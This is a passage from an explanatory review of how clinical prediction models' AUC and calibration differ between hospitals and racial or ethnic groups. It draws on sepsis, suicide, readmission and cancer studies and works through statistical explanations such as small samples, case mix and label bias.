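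The wide range of AUC gaps may be mostly noise. The held-out 10% contained only about 163 stays, or roughly 6 to 15 deaths at the death rates typical of these hospitals (4% to 9%). With ten deaths, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.09, which is enough to produce this spread even if no model got better or worse. The medians are more reliable because they draw on many samples.

One hospital's model stood out, with a median gap of −0.087 in AUC and −0.312 in calibration slope when it was applied at other hospitals. This hospital had a much lower death rate than the others, so its model was trained on fewer deaths. It also had the most stays in the data, so a developer looking for a large training set might well have picked it.

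Singh and colleagues then combined the hospitals into four regions and tested each region's model in the others. The gaps nearly disappeared, with medians of −0.001 for the AUC and −0.008 for the slope. They attribute this to pooling, but the regional models also trained on about three times as many stays, which by itself tends to make predictions less extreme. A single hospital's model could still do noticeably worse at another hospital, which someone who saw only the regional results might miss.

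### Psychiatric readmissions in Boston

Hospitals can differ a great deal even within one city and health system. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied four Boston hospitals that belong to Mass General Brigham. They trained a separate model for each hospital, with equal numbers of patients, to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. The models used age, sex, race, length of stay and four types of diagnosis.

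| Hospital | Stays | Readmitted | Change in odds of readmission per ten extra days in hospital | AUC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General | 18,772 | 43% | −17% | 0.68 |
| McLean | 29,845 | 28% | About 0 | 0.60 or less |
| Brigham and Women's | 1,406 | 33% | +14% | 0.60 or less |
| Faulkner | 1,053 | 21% | +10% | 0.60 or less |

No predictor was statistically significant at all four hospitals. This alone is weak evidence that the hospitals differ, because two of them had so few patients that a real effect could easily have been missed. The stronger evidence is that some predictors had opposite associations at different hospitals. A longer stay was associated with fewer readmissions at Massachusetts General but more at Brigham and Women's and Faulkner, and all three results were significant. An anxiety diagnosis was associated with fewer readmissions at Massachusetts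 General and slightly more at McLean, the two largest hospitals.

A more flexible model, a random forest, raised the AUC at Massachusetts General to 0.74 but made little difference elsewhere. The random forest trained at McLean did almost as well on Massachusetts General's patients as the one trained there, although no model reached a good AUC at McLean. In this case, AUC depended more on the hospital where researchers tested a model than on the one where they trained it. A low AUC at a new hospital may therefore mean that its patients are hard to rank with the available data, and retraining the model there might not help.

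Ren and colleagues also tried giving more weight to patients in the training data who resembled those at the new hospital, but this hardly improved any of the results.

### Studies that published an overall AUC

Wong and colleagues published no overall AUC for the four health systems. The sites shared no patient data, so nobody could compare a case at one site with a control at another. Ren and colleagues also analyzed their hospitals separately, and the averages in the meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues don't add any comparisons between cases and controls from different sites.

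Pooling the patients could have made some of these models look better than they were. Ranking patients at the nine hospitals in the version 1 study only by their hospital's sepsis rate would have given an overall AUC of 0.62, higher than the sepsis model's AUC at three of those hospitals. The same calculation for the four Boston hospitals gives 0.58, close to the best AUC that logistic regression could have achieved within three of them.

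Edelson and colleagues did report an overall AUC for Epic's deterioration model at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. Patel and colleagues show that it was 0.80, while the hospitals ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. Unlike in the chest X-ray study, the overall AUC lies within the hospitals' range, but it would still have misled doctors at the hospital where the AUC was 0.72. That hospital had only 3% of the patients, too few to affect the overall AUC much.

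Dutta and colleagues reported an overall AUC of 0.89 for their nine hospitals. The AUC was almost the same for each type of hospital, at 0.88 for academic centres, 0.90 for community hospitals and 0.89 for small rural ones. They gave no figures for individual hospitals, so differences between hospitals of the same type could remain hidden.

The larger differences were between kinds of patients. The AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who had 74% of the sepsis cases. About two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Roughly half of the case-control pairs used to calculate the overall AUC therefore compare a patient admitted with sepsis to someone who went home without it, and most of those pairs are probably easy to rank.

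Emergency staff have to make that comparison because they don't know in advance who will need a bed, but ward nurses don't, because their patients have already been admitted. Dutta and colleagues also grouped the scores by where the patient was at the time and checked whether sepsis began within eight hours. The AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

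## How much AUC has varied between racial and ethnic groups

Comparisons of AUC between racial and ethnic groups are usually based on far fewer cases than comparisons between hospitals. In the clearest published example of a racial gap, which comes from suicide prediction, one group's AUC is probably based on about three deaths.

### Suicide after mental health visits

R. Yates Coley and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente Washington published that example in 2021. They collected records of 13,980,570 outpatient mental health visits by 1,433,543 people in seven American health systems, and predicted whether the patient would die by suicide within 90 days of each visit. 768 people did, and because each of their visits in those last 90 days counted as a separate case, there were 3,143 cases. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on half the patients and tested both on the other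 half.

The overall AUC was about 0.82, according to Psychiatric News (2021). A longer article, Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021), gives the AUC of each model in each group:

| Group | Visits in the 90 days before a suicide, all data | Deaths in the test half, rough estimate | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
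| White | 2,134 | 260 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 48 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 187 | 23 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 65 | 8 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 3 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Race and ethnicity not recorded | 313 | 38 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

The death counts are estimates, calculated by assuming that every group had the average of about four visits per death and that half the deaths were in the test data.

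The low figures in this table barely show in the overall AUC, because White patients accounted for 68% of the cases and only about one in 22,000 pairs consists of two American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

The evidence is strongest for the gap between patients with no recorded race or ethnicity and White patients. The 95% confidence intervals for the AUC of logistic regression are 0.598 to 0.681 and 0.815 to 0.840, respectively, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

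The published interval for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, 0.513 to 0.686, looks too narrow. The test data for this group include about ten visits that preceded a suicide, and with that number the standard formula gives an interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. Even that could be too narrow, because the formula treats several visits by one person as independent. The model ranked these few people badly, which is weak evidence about how it would rank others.

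For Black patients, the same formula gives a range of about 0.68 to 0.87, which includes the AUC for White patients. Sensitivity differed much more than AUC. When Coley and colleagues flagged the 10% of visits with the highest scores, logistic regression caught 62.2% of White patients' cases (59.2% to 65.0%), 27.5% of cases among patients with no recorded race or ethnicity (21.0% to 34.7%), and 10.0% of Black patients' cases (0% to 23.0%). The random forest caught 52.8%, 29.3% and 6.7%, respectively. Flagging 10% of all visits at random would catch about 10% of cases in any group.

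Sensitivity can be this low despite an AUC of 0.775 because Black patients had the lowest suicide rate, at 0.56 per 10,000 visits compared with 2.65 for White patients. If the model's scores reflect that difference, few Black patients will reach a threshold that applies to everyone, however well the model ranks them against each other.

According to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021), these models were not the ones in clinical use. Kaiser Permanente's clinics instead used models that predict suicide attempts, and an audit of the one used in Washington found no racial or ethnic disparities.

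### Later tests of suicide models

Suicide attempts are much more common than suicide deaths, so they allow better comparisons between groups. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) predicted both outcomes. It used nearly the same mental health visits as Coley's team and added visits to general medical clinics. Its published rates imply that about 2,100 mental health visits by Black patients in the test data were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days, and about eight by a suicide death. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the figures are about 350 and seven. AUCs varied by race, but most of the confidence intervals overlapped and some were very wide.

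Santiago Papini and colleagues tested a model of suicide attempts on 1.4 million mental health visits at Kaiser Permanente Northern California. Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023) reports an overall AUC of 0.85, with little variation between groups. But at 95% specificity, sensitivity was 28% (22% to 36%) for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 48% (35% to 60%) for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, and these intervals barely overlap. American Indian and Alaska Native patients also had the highest rate of attempts, at 19.3 per 1,000 visits compared with 6.5 overall. Groups with equal AUCs can differ in sensitivity at a strict threshold because the AUC summarizes the whole ROC curve, while the threshold corresponds to a single point near one end.

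In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (2024), Haroz, Rebman and colleagues tested two published models at an Indian Health Service facility in the southwestern United States, with the White Mountain Apache Tribe's approval. They used 331,588 visits by 13,761 adults, 94% of whom were American Indian or Alaska Native. One model came from the Mental Health Research Network, which also supported Coley's study, and the other came from Vanderbilt University.

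| | AUC, attempt within 90 days | AUC, death within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mental Health Research Network model | 0.81 (0.77 to 0.85) | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.92) |
| Vanderbilt model | 0.68 (0.64 to 0.72) | 0.63 (0.46 to 0.80) |
| The facility's existing screening | 0.66 (0.63 to 0.70) | 0.48 |

Haroz and colleagues had expected both models to perform worse than in their original populations, but the network's model did well. The results for attempts are more reliable than those for deaths, because 324 patients attempted suicide, while only about 18 of those who died had a suitable visit in the preceding 90 days. The network's model was for primary care, whereas Coley's team built theirs for mental health clinics, so its AUC of 0.86 doesn't contradict the earlier 0.599. The result suggests that health records can be used to rank American Indian patients by suicide risk.

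Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, applied the published weights of the same network's suicide attempt models to patients of UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts. The primary care model had an AUC of 0.67 in primary care, where 86% of visits were by White patients. This was lower than its AUC in a mostly American Indian population. The network's separate model for mental health clinics had an AUC of 0.65 at UMass Memorial.

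Logistic regressions trained on UMass data reached AUCs of 0.76 in primary care and 0.92 in mental health clinics. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers split the data by visit rather than by patient.

Josselyn and colleagues also report that sensitivity for Black patients was zero in some of their tests, and describe this as unfair treatment. But the primary care test data included only one Black patient with a suicide attempt, so sensitivity there could only be 0% or 100%, and the mental health clinic data included only twelve.

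Two other studies found small or inconsistent differences. *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,069,170 visits with a mental health or self-harm diagnosis, 899 of which preceded a suicide within 90 days. The AUC was 0.823 (0.810 to 0.836), and performance was similar across racial and ethnic groups. This is good evidence for large groups. But if American Indian and Alaska Native patients made about 1% of these visits, as they did of the mental health visits in the study by Shortreed and colleagues, only about nine of their visits would have preceded a suicide.

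*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts* describes models at Mass General Brigham in Boston. Among 1.2 million general outpatients, the AUC was higher for White than for Hispanic patients, but in the psychiatric emergency department it was highest for Asian patients. Gender differences were more consistent, with the models performing better for men in every setting.

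### Heart failure, social needs and depression

In a large study, *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning*, Kaur, Hughes and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network at Stanford to predict heart failure within five years from an electrocardiogram (ECG). The network's AUC was almost the same in every racial group, but differences appeared when the researchers also divided patients by age.

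| Group | AUC, all ages | AUC, aged 40 or under |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.77 (0.77 to 0.78) | 0.80 (0.78 to 0.81) |
| Black | 0.78 (0.77 to 0.79) | 0.69 (0.64 to 0.75) |
| Hispanic | 0.79 (0.79 to 0.80) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |
| Asian | 0.78 (0.77 to 0.79) | 0.82 (0.79 to 0.85) |

The AUC gap of 0.11 between young Black and young White patients is nearly four times its standard error, so it would remain statistically significant after correcting for the many possible comparisons among four racial groups and four age groups. Young Black patients contribute few of the pairs used to calculate the AUC for all Black patients, so their low AUC hardly affects the group's AUC. The AUC also fell with age, to 0.66 for patients over 80, and this difference was larger than any between racial groups as a whole.

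Smaller studies have found gaps in both directions. *Comparing the performance of screening surveys versus predictive models* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need social services within 30 days. Its AUC was 0.766 for 347 White patients, 0.753 for 511 Black patients, 0.601 for 203 Hispanic patients and 0.577 for 40 other patients. The need was common, with about 100 cases among the 203 Hispanic patients, so the AUC gap between White and Hispanic patients is about 3.5 times its standard error. The AUC for the 40 other patients has a margin of error of about 0.18.

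A model that predicts depression in cancer patients had its highest AUC for Black patients, at 0.92 (0.84 to 0.99), compared with 0.74 (0.69 to 0.78) for White patients. But it underestimated Black patients' risk, according to *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*. As with the intensive care scores, a group can have the highest AUC and still receive inaccurate risk estimates.

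### Adding race to a colorectal cancer model

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, examined how including race and ethnicity affects a model. They studied 4,230 Kaiser Permanente Southern California patients who had had surgery for colorectal cancer, and used fivefold cross-validation to test models that predicted whether the cancer would return within three years. One model left out race and ethnicity. Another included them and let the effect of cancer stage differ between groups.

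The table also gives error rates at a 5% threshold, which Khor and colleagues chose because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. The numbers of recurrences are estimated from the published rates.

| | All | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences | 474 | 214 | 76 | 122 | 61 |
| AUC without race | 0.75 | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.79) | 0.79 (0.73 to 0.84) | 0.72 (0.66 to 0.77) | 0.72 (0.64 to 0.79) |
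| AUC with race | 0.75 | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.79) | 0.76 (0.70 to 0.82) | 0.71 (0.66 to 0.77) | 0.71 (0.64 to 0.78) |
| Recurrences missed without race | 7.2% | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed with race | 7.3% | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate without race | 68% | 69% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| False positive rate with race | 70% | 64% | 75% | 76% | 82% |

Adding race to the model left the overall AUC at 0.75 and narrowed the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest AUCs from 0.073 to 0.047. The gap narrowed because the AUC for Black patients, which had been the highest, fell by 0.03, and no group's AUC rose. Khor and colleagues still count the narrower gap as less racial bias.

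Both gaps are also about the size that chance would produce. With standard errors like these, four groups with identical true AUCs would have an average gap of about 0.06. For the model without race, the statistic Q is about 4, compared with 3 expected by chance.

Including race changed the error rates more than the AUCs. The model missed fewer recurrences in the three minority groups but raised more false alarms, and the opposite happened among White patients. Like a term for the hospital, a term for race by itself moves a group's patients across the threshold without changing their order. The order changed slightly here because the effect of stage also varied by race.

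Net benefit rose for Hispanic and Asian patients and fell for White and Black patients. Following all Hispanic patients closely had a higher net benefit than using any model the researchers tried, including two more complex ones with an overall AUC of 0.73.

### Models with the same overall AUC

A larger study shows more clearly that two models can have nearly the same overall AUC but treat groups differently. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks on emergency visits to a Boston hospital to predict whether doctors would admit the patient. Only one network used race. The overall AUC was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it.

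Sensitivity, however, fell from 0.535 to 0.432 for Black patients and from 0.489 to 0.389 for Hispanic patients when the network used race. The test data included 7,113 admissions of Black patients and 2,360 of Hispanic patients, so chance can't explain these drops. The network that used race correctly flagged about 730 fewer Black patients and 240 fewer Hispanic patients. On average, using race lowered the predicted probability of admission by 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for White patients. Because doctors decide whom to admit, the results don't show which network better reflects patients' need for a bed.

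Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models with similar overall performance make different predictions for the same patients. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, measures it in a subgroup S as the largest difference in AUC between any two models that are nearly tied overall:

M(S) = largest value of |AUC_S(f) − AUC_S(g)|

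Here f and g can be any models whose overall AUC is within 0.02 of the best one, so M(S) is at least as large as the difference between any two of these tied models. M(S) could be large in a small subgroup. In the earlier example, a model that failed completely for one patient in twenty lost only about 0.01 of its overall AUC, so it would count as tied with a model that served everyone equally well.

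Adu Bonsu compared how well a random forest and a logistic regression predicted death in intensive care across 158 subgroups. In nine subgroups, the difference between the models' AUCs was distinguishable from a preset minimum. Only one of the nine, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was large enough for a reliable test.

However, the two models were not tied. As Adu Bonsu acknowledges, the logistic regression's overall AUC was 0.049 below the best model's, which exceeds the 0.02 limit for a tie. Some of the subgroup differences may reflect the logistic regression being a weaker model, so the Boston admissions study is better evidence that tied models can perform differently in subgroups.

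### Separating race from hospital

When patients come from several hospitals, a racial group's AUC depends partly on which hospitals its members use. In the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues, Black patients accounted for 66% of encounters at Emory, 43% at MetroHealth, 15% in Michigan and 5% at OHSU. The AUC was 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth, compared with 0.82 in Michigan and 0.85 at OHSU.

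Even if the model ranked Black and White patients equally well at every site, their average AUCs would differ, because about 90% of Black patients with sepsis were at Emory or MetroHealth, compared with 37% of White patients with sepsis. Weighting each site's AUC by the group's number of cases there gives an average of 0.90 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients. The 0.03 gap is about five times its standard error, so a researcher could report a highly significant racial difference that exists at none of the four sites.

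Pooling the patients before calculating each group's AUC would also create many comparisons that mean little, because the same score means different things at different sites. About 60% of the case-control pairs among Black patients and 74% among White patients would compare people at different sites.

The remedy is to calculate a separate AUC for each group at each site. The next table shows how many sepsis cases each of these AUCs would be based on, with the approximate 95% margin of error in brackets. The margins assume that each group's AUC equals the site's AUC.

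| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,078 (±0.02) | 1,946 (±0.01) | 629 (±0.02) | 1,129 (±0.01) |
| Black | 137 (±0.04) | 53 (±0.07) | 1,074 (±0.01) | 560 (±0.02) |
| Asian | 32 (±0.09) | 68 (±0.06) | 68 (±0.05) | 30 (±0.07) |
| Hispanic, any race | 45 (±0.08) | 231 (±0.03) | 99 (±0.04) | 164 (±0.03) |

Even in this large study, some racial and ethnic groups had only 30 to 50 cases at a given site. An AUC gap between Black and White patients would have to reach about 0.05 in Michigan and 0.07 at OHSU to be statistically significant, compared with 0.02 at Emory and MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues checked each site separately and found no major differences by race beyond what the groups' sepsis rates would suggest. This evidence is fairly strong for Black and White patients at Emory and MetroHealth, and weaker elsewhere.

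Researchers can recover most of the lost precision by calculating the difference in AUC between Black and White patients at each site and averaging the four differences. With inverse-variance weights, the average would have a margin of error of about 0.013, almost the same as if they had ignored site. But Emory and MetroHealth would have 88% of the weight, so researchers would learn little about the other two sites from the average.

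This method needs several cases from each group at the same site. Coley's data probably included about five suicides by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, spread over as many as seven health systems. At the Indian Health Service facility, all but one of the 353 patients who attempted or died by suicide were American Indian or Alaska Native, so the facility has no other group to compare them with.

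## Why AUC differs between groups

Two groups can have very different AUCs even when a model makes no mistakes and the gap is too large to be chance. Suppose a model gives every patient in two groups their exact true risk. In the wide group, half the patients have a risk of 5% and half have 35%. In the narrow group, half have 15% and half have 25%. The average risk is 20% in both. With 1,000 patients in each group, the numbers are:

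| Group | True risk and score | Patients | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 35% | 500 | 175 | 325 |
| Wide | 5% | 500 | 25 | 475 |
| Narrow | 25% | 500 | 125 | 375 |
| Narrow | 15% | 500 | 75 | 425 |

Each group has 200 × 800 = 160,000 case-control pairs. Counting ties as half, the AUCs are:

- Wide group: (175 × 475 + ½ × (175 × 325 + 25 × 475)) / 160,000 = 0.73
- Narrow group: (125 × 425 + ½ × (125 × 375 + 75 × 425)) / 160,000 = 0.58

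The narrow group's patients are harder to rank because they are more alike. AUC therefore partly measures how spread out the true risks are. For any model whose risks are all correct:

AUC = ½ + D / (4m(1 − m))

Here m is the average risk, and D is the average difference between the risks of two randomly chosen patients. D is 0.15 in the wide group and 0.05 in the narrow group.

The average risk also affects AUC. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (Stern, 2021) gives formulas for the AUC under several distributions of risk. If risks are spread evenly between 0% and 2%, a correct model has an AUC of 0.67. If they are spread evenly between 49% and 51%, the AUC is only 0.51. Both ranges are two percentage points wide, but a one-point difference is much larger relative to an average risk of 1% than to one of 50%.

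Equal event rates don't rule out this explanation. Pigot and colleagues found AUC differences of 0.03 to 0.07 between groups of heart transplant recipients. Death rates for White, Black and Hispanic recipients were within half a percentage point of each other, so the researchers conclude that event rates did not cause the differences. That may be right, but the groups could still differ in how widely their risks vary, as the wide and narrow groups do.

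Sorting patients by severity tends to make those within each group more alike. In the nine-hospital sepsis study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUC was 0.88 for emergency patients whom triage nurses rated "urgent", 0.86 for "emergent" and 0.74 for "immediate", the most serious category. Smaller differences between patients might also partly explain why version 1 of Epic's sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more cancer and chronic illness.

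### Prognosis and diagnosis

A change in case mix can alter either the AUC or the calibration, depending on whether the predictors cause the outcome or the outcome causes the predictors, as van Amsterdam argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024).

In prognosis, the predictors usually help cause the outcome, as age and cholesterol contribute to a later heart attack. A specialist clinic may see older patients than a family doctor, but patients with the same age and cholesterol should have the same risk in both places. A correct model therefore stays calibrated in both, while its AUC changes with how widely patients' risks vary.

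In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings used to predict it, such as chest pain during a heart attack. The disease may be more common at one clinic, but patients who have it should have much the same findings everywhere, and so should patients who don't. The score distributions of cases and controls then stay the same, and so does the AUC. In the example with seven patients, giving each control nine copies left the AUC at 0.79. But calibration changes. If a patient has a 20% risk at a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, a patient with the same findings has a 50% risk at a clinic where half do.

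Van Amsterdam simulated both situations. The AUCs below follow from the settings of that simulation, for models that are correct where they were developed:

| Setting | Prognosis: average risk | Prognosis: AUC | Diagnosis: event rate | Diagnosis: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 9% | 0.70 | 20% | 0.76 |
| Family doctor | 33% | 0.65 | 33% | 0.76 |
| Hospital | 33% | 0.61 | 50% | 0.76 |

If this account is right, AUC should vary more between studies for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. Van Amsterdam checked this in 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times as large for prognostic models (95% confidence interval 3 to 15). But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data included no comparable figures for calibration.

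Many real models mix the two types of predictor. A sepsis model may use age, which affects the chance of infection, and fever, which results from infection. For such a model, neither the AUC nor the calibration has to stay the same across settings. Van Amsterdam adds that if both do stay the same, the settings may have had similar patients, so stable results are weaker evidence of a robust model than they seem.

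### Why equal performance is the wrong test

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to racial and other groups. They consider the best possible model, which gives each patient the correct probability for the available predictors. Groups might differ in their predictors, in the risk associated with the same predictors, in their event rates, or in how the disease presents. In each of these situations, even the best possible model may perform better in some groups than in others. A performance gap is therefore not enough to show that a model is unfair, even with unlimited data.

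They propose comparing each group with the whole population after reweighting the population to resemble that group in one respect. Whether the gap disappears is a clue to its cause:

| What the reweighting matches | When the gap should disappear |
|---|---|
| Predictors | Patients with the same predictors have the same risk in every group |
| Outcome | Cases have similar predictors in every group, and so do controls |
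| Score | The same score means the same risk in every group |

(Matching on predictors or outcome works this way for models that don't use the patient's group as a predictor.)

Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data, with models that predicted either whether people had an income above $50,000 or whether they had public health insurance. Matching on predictors explained more of the racial differences in performance for income than for insurance. For insurance, adding race improved the predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people of different races had different chances of having public insurance even when their other recorded characteristics were the same.

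The argument assumes that the data represent the patients the model is for, that the outcomes are recorded without bias, and that accurate predictions are good for every group. It also mostly concerns the best possible model, which hospitals don't have. Suppose a model leaves out a blood test that helps prediction only in older patients. A group with many older patients will have a lower AUC than other groups, and the gap will disappear after matching on age, even though adding the blood test would help that group. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate this kind of poor fit from a harmless difference in case mix.

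### Faults that lower a group's AUC

A predictor can have a weaker effect in one group than the model assumes. *Model-Based ROC Curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2021) gives an example with one predictor and an AUC of 0.740. The AUC falls to 0.641 if the predictor varies half as much in a new population, and also if it varies as much as before but has half the effect. With less variation, every predicted risk is still right, but with the weaker effect, the model gives some patients a risk of 88% when their true risk is 73%. A calibration plot can distinguish the two situations even though their AUCs are the same.

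A model may also have learned from too few cases in a group. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, a 2018 paper, divides gaps in error rates into three parts: variance, bias and noise. Variance is error that comes from limited training data, and collecting data from more patients in the group can reduce it. Bias, in the statistical sense, arises when the type of model is too simple to fit every group. Noise is error that the available predictors can't explain, and reducing it requires better predictors. The method applies to errors at a threshold, not to AUC, but the remedies for gaps in AUC are similar. To check whether more data would help, a developer can retrain the model on increasing numbers of the group's patients and see whether its AUC on new patients is still rising.

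Missing measurements can make a group with widely varying risks look like the narrow group. Suppose a second population has the same true risks as the wide group, half at 5% and half at 35%, but its patients rarely get an important laboratory test. With the remaining predictors, the model can only separate the patients into two halves. One half has two low-risk patients for every high-risk one, so its average risk is 15%. The other has the reverse, so its average is 25%. The model predicts these averages, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is only 0.58. With the missing test, it could reach 0.73. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove that a low AUC is harmless.

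Some groups may get fewer tests even when they are equally ill. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared Black and White emergency patients at two teaching hospitals, matched on age, sex, main complaint and triage score. This is a good design because a simple comparison of testing rates would mix differences in care with differences in how sick patients were on arrival.

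Less accurate measurements also lower the AUC. If scores are normally distributed and the AUC is 0.80, adding random error with a standard deviation three quarters as large as the scores' own lowers the AUC to 0.75. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) found in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* that differences in how places measure predictors can harm both discrimination and calibration enough to make a model useless.

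Treatment can also lower an AUC. If doctors at one hospital treat high-risk patients effectively, some who would have had the event avoid it and are counted as controls despite their high scores. The model then appears to rank patients less accurately there than at a hospital with less effective treatment.

### Outcomes recorded differently

The recorded outcome, or label, can differ from what happened to the patient. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines label bias as a systematic mismatch between the two that differs between groups. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model trained to predict whether a doctor has ever diagnosed a patient with diabetes. People who seldom see a doctor may have diabetes without a diagnosis, so the model underestimates their risk. This could lead to too little screening in every group, especially among racial and ethnic minorities.

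Researchers often label untested patients as not having the disease. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* examines what happens when doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. If the groups have the same predictors and the same risks, a model trained on these labels performs equally well in both. A performance gap can appear if doctors undertest the higher-risk group, but undertesting the lower-risk group creates no gap under the paper's simplified assumptions.

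These results concern performance measured against the true outcome. A hospital usually has only the recorded outcome, which can make the AUC look better or worse than it is. In the wide group, for example, the true AUC is 0.73:

- If doctors find all 175 cases among the high-risk patients but only 5 of the 25 among the low-risk patients, the measured AUC rises to 0.79.
- If doctors miss half the cases at each level of risk, it falls to 0.71.

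A group can therefore appear to have a better model because doctors overlook the same patients that the model scores too low to flag.

The choice of definition affects gaps between groups as well as the overall AUC. The three sepsis definitions that Dutta and colleagues compared serve different purposes. The Adult Sepsis Event is for public health surveillance, Sepsis-3 is common in research, and SEP-1 is the basis for reporting hospital quality. These are the results for all 198,494 patient encounters and for several groups:

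| | Adult Sepsis Event | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| AUC, all patients | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| AUC, White | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| AUC, Black | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| AUC, not Hispanic | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| AUC, Hispanic | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| AUC, academic hospitals | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| AUC, community hospitals | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

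The AUC gap between Hispanic and other patients is 0.06 when sepsis is defined by the Adult Sepsis Event but only 0.02 with SEP-1. The gap between academic and community hospitals likewise shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01. The direction of these gaps doesn't change, but their size depends heavily on the definition of sepsis.

### Scoring whole stays or single predictions

Sepsis models repeatedly update each patient's score, so researchers must decide which scores to compare. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested version 2 of Epic's model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays.

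The patient-level analysis used one score per stay. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began. For everyone else, it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86.

The prediction-level analysis started two hours after admission. At each hour, the researchers took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The hourly AUCs averaged 0.62. When the researchers also simulated the common hospital practice of muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the average fell to 0.53.

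The study attributes the higher patient-level AUC partly to the choice of scores. False alarms more than eight hours before sepsis don't count against the model. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), so they had fewer chances to get a high score. Case mix probably contributes too, because with such short stays, later hourly AUCs compare only patients who were sick enough to stay.

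The two figures measure different things, so neither is simply correct. The patient-level method could create a gap in AUC between groups. If one group's patients wait longer to go home, those without sepsis have more chances to reach a high score, and the group's AUC falls even though the model is no worse for that group.

### The AUC expected if the model were correct

Researchers can calculate what a group's AUC should be if all the predicted risks are right. They need only the predictions, not the outcomes. A patient with a predicted risk p counts as p of a case and 1 − p of a control:

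expected AUC = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) × rank(i, j) / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

The sums run over all pairs of patients i and j, and rank(i, j) is 1 if pᵢ is higher than pⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The expected AUC is 0.73 for the wide group and 0.58 for the narrow group, the same as the observed AUCs. If the observed AUC is well below the expected one, the predictions are wrong in that group. Sadatsafavi and colleagues extend the calculation to the whole ROC curve.

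Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, combine this test with refitting, which means estimating new weights for the same predictors from the group's own patients. They built a model in one trial to predict death within six months of a brain injury, with an AUC of 0.71, and tested it in 14 other studies. Four of these illustrate the possible results:

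| Study | Observed AUC | Expected AUC | AUC after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

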